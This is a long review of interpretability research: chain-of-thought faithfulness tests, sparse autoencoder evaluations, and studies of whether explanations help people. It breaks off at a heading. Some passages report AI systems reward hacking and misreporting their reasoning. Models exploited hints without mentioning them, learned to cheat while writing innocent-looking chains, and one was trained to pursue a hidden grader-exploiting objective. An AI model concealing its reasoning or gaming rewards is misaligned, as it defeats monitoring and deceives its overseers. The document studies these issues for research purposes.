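### Hints given to reasoning models

By 2025, developers were using reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic tested two of them, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and others put the answer in made-up metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude's chain mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that described unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

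Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers, hoping it would rely more on its chains. The mention rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a final experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios under 2% of their chains mentioned doing so.

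Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar test. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, R1 described the opinion's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the reasoning training. But R1's rate was only 25% when black squares marked the suggested answers, and close to zero when the user asked "Are you sure?" after a first answer. An average over hints therefore depends heavily on which hints the researchers choose.

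Some chains of thought that don't mention the hint may also be accurate, because the model could have reached the hinted answer by chance. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1–5% of the time because of randomness or small changes in wording, compared with roughly 10–30% of the time when the prompt included a hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint that Anthropic had used. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8%, almost twice what Anthropic had found. Both studies drew their questions from the same two benchmarks, so differences in task or definition don't easily explain the gap.

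Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers decide whether a chain mentions a hint. Young ran three automatic classifiers on the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates of mention differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, some classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than they would by chance. The result also depends on which text researchers examine. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint and suppress it, but final answers leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

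Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably isn't the real reason for its answer. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one model but was 0.37% in R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. This test detects a hidden influence only if it makes the model contradict itself, so the low rates don't conflict with the results of the hint tests.

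### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A language model's computation runs along many paths at once, so any readable account must leave something out. To test this, they ran the hint test on five models and then applied two other tests to the chains that had left out the hint.

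The filler test replaces the whole chain with three dots, and the chain counts as faithful if the answer changes. The unlearning test adjusts the model's weights so that it forgets one step of the chain, then checks whether the answer it gives without a chain changes. The chain counts as faithful if forgetting any one of its steps changes that answer. The table adds up the published counts over all tasks and hints. The unlearning test was not run on the two largest models.

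| Model | Switched answers whose chain left out the hint | Of those tested, passed the filler test | Of those tested, passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 of 4,910 (93%) | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 of 755 (99%) | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 of 2,538 (99%) | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 of 987 (90%) | 32 of 890 (4%) | – |
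| Qwen-3-32B | 593 of 673 (88%) | 151 of 587 (26%) | – |

Zaman and Srivastava emphasize that other tests rated over half of the flagged chains faithful in some models. However, the share varies widely, and hardly any of Llama-3.3-70B's chains passed the filler test. Llama-3-8B's 48% is based on about a tenth of its flagged chains, because most of the others were empty or contained only meaningless symbols.

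Few chains can pass both of the additional tests. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain, while a chain passes the filler test only when removing it changes the answer. With black squares as filler on ARC Easy, for example, 58 of Llama-3.2-3B's 95 flagged chains passed the filler test and only 34 were eligible for the unlearning test. The two sets of results therefore don't independently confirm that the same chains are faithful.

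The filler test checks whether the answer depends on the chain, while the hint test checks whether the chain mentions a particular cause of the answer. The chain about the triangle could pass the filler test and would fail the hint test, and both results would be correct.

Zaman and Srivastava also introduced faithful@k, which is meant to separate chains that happen to leave out the hint from models that never mention it. For each question, they generate 128 chains with the hint in the prompt. They keep the n chains that lead to the hinted answer and count the c chains among them that mention the hint. Then

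faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. The fraction is the chance that none of k randomly chosen chains mentions the hint, so faithful@k is the chance that at least one does. If one of four chains mentions the hint and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no mention, so faithful@2 is 0.5.

With the professor hint, the score for Gemma-3-4B rose to nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata or black-squares hints, the score barely rose for most models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight limits on output length, and that the differences between the curves are evidence against the idea that chains mention hints at random.

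Faithful@k can't support so strong a conclusion. It can only rise or stay level as k grows, and it rises for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If 10 of 100 chains mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84. If none do, the score stays at zero. Different mention rates are therefore enough to produce both the steep and the flat curves. Generating more chains also doesn't give any single chain more space to mention the hint. Someone who reads one chain needs faithful@1, although a monitoring system that can generate many chains might benefit from the higher score at larger k.

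Their third experiment, which measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain, is more persuasive. Suppose the hinted answer has a 10% probability with the original question and chain. If adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 points. If keeping the original question but using the chain written under the hint raises it to 50%, the indirect effect is 40 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero in all three small models on all three tasks, even though the chains didn't mention the hint.

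So these chains helped to produce the answers, but they could still mislead. In one published example, the chain reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which led to the hinted answer. A reader would not know that a hint was behind the odd interpretation.

Barez and colleagues reply only briefly. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Under their definition, a chain is faithful only if it includes all the critical causes of an answer, and a hint that changes the answer seems to be such a cause. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, and narrower than the two papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain needn't describe every internal step, and they call some chains that leave out a shortcut "lossy, not false".

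### Self-consistency and internal computation

Another objection, made in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), is that many of these tests measure self-consistency and never examine the computation they are supposed to check. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, define self-consistency as agreement between the factors that influence a model's answer and those its explanation cites. Two models could both switch to the professor's answer and mention the professor, one because the opinion affected its reasoning and the other because it repeats whatever is in the prompt. They would get the same score on the hint test.

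The 2023 paper proposed CC-SHAP, which uses SHAP to compare the prompt words that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation. This measure needs no planted hint, but it relies on an attribution method, and attribution methods disagree with one another. Admoni and colleagues made a similar comparison for explanations written after the answer. For one Llama model and dataset, the average rank correlation between the two sets of word scores was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of Integrated Gradients. Training a model to score higher with one method did not improve its score with the other.

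The objection has less force against tests that damage the chain, because the chain is an input to the answer and changing it is an experiment on part of the process. However, if a model corrects an inserted mistake, the answer stays the same, and the test wrongly suggests that the answer did not depend on the chain. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that reasoning models are mostly robust to such changes.

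Researchers can also compare the written reasoning with the model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues describe a prompt that contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The chain of thought presented a calculation that led to 4, but a trace of the internal activity indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen the intermediate value 0.8 to fit. If the tracing method is reliable, this is stronger evidence that the written reasoning is false than a failure to mention the hint would be.

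*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that without an answer key, there is no accepted way to decide which test is right. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures of faithfulness gave opposite verdicts on 48% of written explanations for one set of questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that the existing measures capture different aspects of faithfulness and aren't interchangeable.

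The measures may also fail when the answer is wrong, which is when people need them most. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) found that automatic measures could partly separate faithful from unfaithful chains when the answer was correct. Most of the unfaithful chains led to wrong answers, and on those answers no automatic measure did detectably better than chance. A language model acting as judge did better, but its score also fell, from 0.83 on correct answers to 0.68 on wrong ones.

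### What a written chain can support

The sequence fits Chaszczewicz's second and third stages better than the first. Wei and colleagues showed that chains of thought improved answers, but not that the chains explained those answers, though they looked like explanations. Failed tests followed within two years, and conflicting results by 2025. Many of the conflicts disappear once the two questions are separated, but the two results for DeepSeek-R1 remain hard to reconcile.

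Researchers can show that an answer depends on its chain, for a given model and task, by changing the chain and checking whether the answer changes. The answer is most likely to depend on the chain when the model can't do the task without writing out the steps, as on AQuA. Most hint tests give the model the answer, so it doesn't need to reason. Anthropic acknowledged this limit and suggested that on harder tasks a model might have to reveal its real reasoning. Barez and colleagues cite work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which models cheated on complex tasks and the cheating was visible in their chains. But when Baker's team also penalized suspicious chains during training, the models learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking ones.

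No test described here can show that a chain includes every important cause, because each test can detect only causes that researchers planted or contradictions that happened to appear. A chain that describes a plan to cheat is good reason to investigate, but the absence of any sign of cheating is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In a medical or legal decision, an expert can check the argument in a sensible chain but can't tell from it whether something else, such as a patient's race, influenced the answer.

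Models may also depend less on the chain as they improve. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) examined how well models reason without a written chain and how far they can control what they write in one. Models that predicted text better before further training, and models with certain design changes, reasoned better without a chain. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain. The researchers expect chains to become harder to use for monitoring as models become more capable, but acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies.

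## Sparse autoencoders, 2023–2026: learned features against random baselines

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates a language model's internal activity into a list of concepts that people can name, without relying on the model's written account of its reasoning. SAEs became popular after Anthropic published a detailed demonstration in October 2023, a few months after Chaszczewicz described the three stages. Research on SAEs could not have shaped that description, so it is a fairer test of the pattern than the cases the description was based on.

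### From neurons to features

When a language model processes a token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. In many layers, each number belongs to one neuron. The activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time because neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A possible reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work if only a few of the concepts occur at the same time.

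An SAE is a small neural network that searches for those combinations. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of feature activations fᵢ, and its decoder uses them to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = b_d + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Wₑ contains the encoder's learned weights, b_d and bₑ are learned offsets, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i, meaning the combination of neurons that represents it. Training minimizes

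loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes feature activity, which leaves most features at zero for any one token. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly.

Suppose two neurons have activations of (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the offsets, the SAE can rebuild the activations exactly by setting the first two features to 3 and 4, or by setting only the third to 5. The feature activations add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature. If the third direction represents Korean text, the SAE has replaced two ambiguous activations with one that is interpretable.

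The sparse autoencoder's loss doesn't measure whether features are meaningful, so the method relies on the assumption that a sparse description will also be a meaningful one. The loss also doesn't measure how later layers use the activations, so a feature could describe the text without affecting the model's output.

Features need labels before anyone can use them, but there are too many to label by hand. Software therefore collects passages in which a feature is active, and a language model writes a short description of what the passages have in common. The description's score depends on how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active in other passages.

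### The first demonstration

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one SAE with 4,096 features. One of its features responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. At high activation levels, the share was 98%. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron did the same job. The researchers acknowledged choosing this feature and a few others because they were easy to analyse.

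One of the researchers rated how well a single explanation fitted the activity of each of 162 features and neurons, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not even guess what the typical neuron represented. The ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to respond to only one if one examines only the passages that activate it most. Claude, which wrote and tested the labels, also did better with features than with neurons.

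When the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's version of them, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide. With a larger SAE of 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. The researchers also shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of that SAE's features were for single words, such as "span" and "file", but the researchers could not make sense of most of the others.

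This evidence was unusually strong for a first demonstration. Researchers didn't run a randomization test on saliency maps until five years after the method was introduced. But the model was very small, the only human rater was a member of the team, and the analysis left out 460 features that were inactive or almost never active. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

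### Readable features in random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the randomization test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on versions with random weights. For 100 features from each SAE, they showed a language model the feature's label and some passages with marked tokens, and asked it which passages were marked correctly.

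In the largest model, the labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. In the smallest models, they scored lower with random weights, which fits the earlier result for one layer. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the labels then scored little better than chance.

A random network can produce readable features because it preserves differences between words. If "span" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, random weights will turn it into another fairly consistent list. An SAE can learn a feature for that list, and "the word 'span'" will be an accurate label. Like the outline of a bird in an untrained classifier's saliency map, the label describes the input, not anything the network has learned.

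Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "span" scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight words scores 3. Features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. SAEs therefore seem to pick up something that training produces, although average label scores don't show it. Heap and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites their result as an example of a method that finds plausible explanations in random networks.

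### Comparisons with simpler tools

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built from SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, mainly using the language model Gemma-2-9B. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a property of a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples.

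The encoder computes features from the activations, so the features can't add information but can make the right pattern easier to learn. This should help most when examples are few or unreliable, so Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on as few as two examples, on very unequal classes, and on data with up to half the labels wrong. They also tested probes on text that differed from the training data.

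In most of these comparisons, a hypothetical researcher tried several methods and kept the one that did best on a validation set. With plentiful, balanced data, this researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered average performance on new examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. They also did no better than ordinary probes when labels were wrong, and often did worse on unfamiliar text.

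The top eight features for a probe that had to detect the phrase "living room" included one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". The second was probably included because of a coincidence in the training data, and keeping only the first made the probe slightly better on unfamiliar text. The labels helped expose the problem, but an ordinary probe would still have been the better detector.

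Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. Lewis Smith and colleagues found that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than SAE-based probes did, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team then made SAE research a lower priority. Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

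SAEs also did badly at steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept, for instance by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations. *AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods and found that simple ones, including asking for the concept in the prompt, beat SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly reversed this result on the same benchmark. When they used labelled examples to select and name the features, SAEs came close to LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights. This suggests that the SAEs already contained useful directions, and that *AxBench* steered with the wrong ones because the automatic labels were unreliable. The result doesn't restore the method's original appeal, which was that it could find and name concepts without labelled examples. Anyone who has such examples can also use them to train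 a simpler tool.

### Frozen autoencoders

Heap and colleagues had randomized the language model, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE. They first tested four SAE designs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated these 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and checked whether the SAEs recovered the directions.

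When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 feature directions; BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the problem was solvable. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK then recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them for the most common features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and rare features are the most likely to be missing.

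Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- The frozen decoder gives every feature a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when each feature should be active.
- The frozen encoder uses random weights to decide which inputs activate each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
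- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The researchers ran four tests. The first measures how much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces. The second measures how accurately a language model can use a feature's label to identify the passages that activate the feature. The third checks whether a concept, such as the topic of a news story, can be detected from a single feature. In the fourth, the researchers swap some feature values between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to try to make the language model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score for this fourth test is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

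The table gives results for the JumpReLU design in the first row and BatchTopK in the others.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detection with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

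Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match fully trained SAEs, but on most of the tests only the soft-frozen decoder does, and it is much less random than its name suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions have a cosine similarity of about 0, give or take 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The soft-frozen SAE may therefore do well because it has learned a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting directions, which suggests that small movements are enough to reconstruct activations well.

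The high score for labels is also less surprising given that the encoder was free to learn. A label describes when a feature is active, and the encoder determines that. The frozen encoder is the better control for this test, and only about 30% of its features had labels with an accuracy above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5).

In the editing test, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others alone. The frozen decoder's gain over that score is roughly half of a trained SAE's gain, or less.

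The criticism is strongest for single-feature detection, where even completely frozen directions did as well as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of features. If one random feature in a thousand tracked a concept fairly well, an SAE of this size would contain about 74 such features, and the test uses only the best one. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence of what the SAE has learned.

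Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs. They recommend the restricted versions as a minimum standard for new designs. The two fully frozen versions suit this purpose better than the soft-frozen one.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Most of the negative results concern known concepts. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests and has examples of them should train a probe, but training one requires knowing what to look for. An SAE provides thousands of labelled candidate concepts, including some that nobody would have thought to test.

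Feature labels also don't need to be as accurate when researchers use SAEs for discovery. A researcher who finds a suspicious feature can check it by other means, so a wrong label wastes time but need not lead to a wrong conclusion. Not finding a suspicious feature is much weaker evidence, given how many rare features the SAEs missed in the artificial data. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE features could reveal faults in datasets, such as mislabeled examples, but then got similar results with simpler methods that used no SAE.

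The best-known example of discovery is a 2025 audit by Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using SAEs, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The audit shows that SAEs can contribute to a successful investigation, but not how much they contributed, because the successful teams also had access to the training data.

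### A return to neurons

In late 2026, several researchers disputed the premise that makes SAEs necessary, that neurons are unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the early evidence for superposition and now thinks that evidence was misread. On this account, neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts usually started with one concept and expanded to neighbouring ones. One neuron, for example, first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

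This estimate is hard to compare with the median score of 0 that neurons received in 2023, because the model is far larger and Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends heavily on how many weak activations one counts. Bricken and colleagues had deliberately included them.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether weak activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to zero for each token. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, which a language model used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy comparison, much like the label test that partly frozen SAEs passed. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description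 repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied within three weeks. The Qwen model sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons and one shared group, and Tigges and colleagues had left the shared group untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%, although a more efficient selection needs only 12%. Across 23 models, with the same limit on the rise in error, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is still thousands of neurons per layer in the largest model, compared with 80 to 320 active features in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested. Neurons may each be readable and still be too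 numerous for anyone to read.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic, examines how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part of the original evidence against neurons may therefore have come from looking only at their inputs.

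Learned dictionaries may still be needed for the residual stream, the shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably compress concepts there but not in the neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on neurons, while Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream.

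Neurons also have the advantage of needing no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. The neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, as SAE features had been.

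### Fit with the three stages

SAEs only partly fit the first stage, because the original work used a simple setting but complex tests. They fit the second stage well, because researchers developed many more designs and broader tests exposed serious limits within two years.

The third stage, contradictory evaluations, fits SAEs less well than it fit saliency maps or graph explainers. The evaluations mostly agree that SAEs are not the best tool for detecting known concepts, and this agreement counts against Chaszczewicz's claim even though it is unfavourable to the method. The steering results look contradictory, but they probably differ because researchers chose the features in different ways. It remains unsettled whether features belong to the model or only to the text, because the usual scores can't distinguish between the two.

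Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change to the need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour, and to concern that the models' written reasoning will become less informative. These reasons are about urgency, so the change is not itself evidence that SAE features are wrong.

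## Tests on real tasks, 2018–2026: whether explanations help people decide or find faults

Most of the tests so far measure how well an explanation matches a model, which doesn't show whether it helps people with a real task. Since 2018, a few research groups have scored explanations by how well people do a task with their help. These results also conflict, but differences in experimental design explain much of the disagreement.

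### The comparison an experiment needs

Suppose doctors make the right decision in 70% of cases when working alone and in 80% when they see a model's output and an explanation of it. The output alone might have produced the whole improvement, so the experiment needs a third condition in which doctors see the output without the explanation. If they are right in 80% of cases there too, the explanation added nothing, while a result of 85% would mean that the explanation made their decisions less accurate.

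A well-known study of anaesthesia, published in a journal in 2018, lacked this condition. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and lists the factors behind the estimate, such as a high body mass index. Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and estimated the same risk, 198 times at the start of surgery and 523 times during it. Each doctor had the system's help for about half the cases.

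Each score in the table is the chance that a case in which oxygen fell received a higher risk estimate than a case in which it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Source of the estimate | Start of surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Doctors with risk score and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| System alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The system clearly helped the doctors. But Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* that this is no evidence that the explanations helped, because no doctor saw the score without an explanation. A doctor who ignored the explanations and copied the score would have done better than the assisted doctors did. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who departed from the system's estimate were more likely to be wrong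 than right. The explanations may have encouraged those departures or prevented others.

The experiment also did not test the main practical argument for the explanations, that they would tell doctors which risk factors to change, because the doctors only estimated risks and never chose a treatment. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP has since become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesiology, but the field still has no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

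### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Two studies of online fraud did include all three conditions. In both, a retailer's model gave each purchase a risk score, and analysts reviewed the purchases the model was unsure about. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts 200 transactions without the score, 200 with it, and 300 with the score and an explanation from each of three explainers. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most influential features. The researchers selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

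Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included four of the seven researchers from the first study, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made several changes:

- They used 500 transactions per condition and kept the natural fraud rate of 15%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions.
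- Two placebo conditions showed fake explanations, one with random features and one with irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| Condition | 2021 accuracy | 2021 seconds | 2022 accuracy | 2022 revenue lost | 2022 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
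| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

The first study concluded that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations restored some of the lost accuracy. The second concluded that the score made them faster and more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions.

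The two studies disagree less about explanations than this suggests, because neither established that explanations improve decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The studies disagree more about the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points in one and raised it by almost 6 in the other.

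The fraud rate explains part of the difference. In the first study, analysts without the score caught 35.9% of the frauds and correctly approved 84.3% of the legitimate purchases. At a fraud rate of 15%, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of

0.15 × 35.9% + 0.85 × 84.3% = 77.0%

which is almost exactly what the second study found. The same calculation gives 78–81% for the three explainers. At the natural fraud rate, then, all three would have beaten the transaction data alone, which reverses the first study's ranking even if the analysts decide exactly as before. However, the score without an explanation would still have come last, at 72%, so the fraud rate can't account for the conflict over the score. Chance might, since the first study had only 200 transactions in each of the two conditions and its result was borderline (p = 0.08). Amarasinghe and colleagues also suggest that the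 artificial fraud rate clashed with what the analysts expected from experience.

The choice of measure matters just as much. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition. In the revenue calculation, approving a fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, while blocking a legitimate customer costs 0.8 times its value. A correctly approved purchase is worth four times its value, because the customer may return. If all purchases had the same value, approving everything would lose

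(0.15 × 3) / (0.85 × 4) = 13%

of the possible revenue, which is worse than any condition in the table. In the second study, the score raised accuracy mainly by reducing false alarms, which are cheap, so the revenue lost barely changed.

The recorded times include a ten-minute penalty for each transaction passed to a senior analyst. The score reduced these referrals from 5.9% to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved. The conditions with explanations came last, when practice should have made the analysts faster, so practice can't explain why the explanations slowed them down. It may explain why they were slower with SHAP, the first explainer they saw, than with the random features, which came near the end.

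Confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. The analysts could tell real explanations from fake ones and were less confident with the fakes, but their decisions were about as good with either. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, even though they lost the most revenue with LIME (the difference in revenue was not significant).

The second study is better designed for this purpose, but it also involved only three analysts and covered only transactions on which the model was uncertain. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed.

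### Placebo explanations

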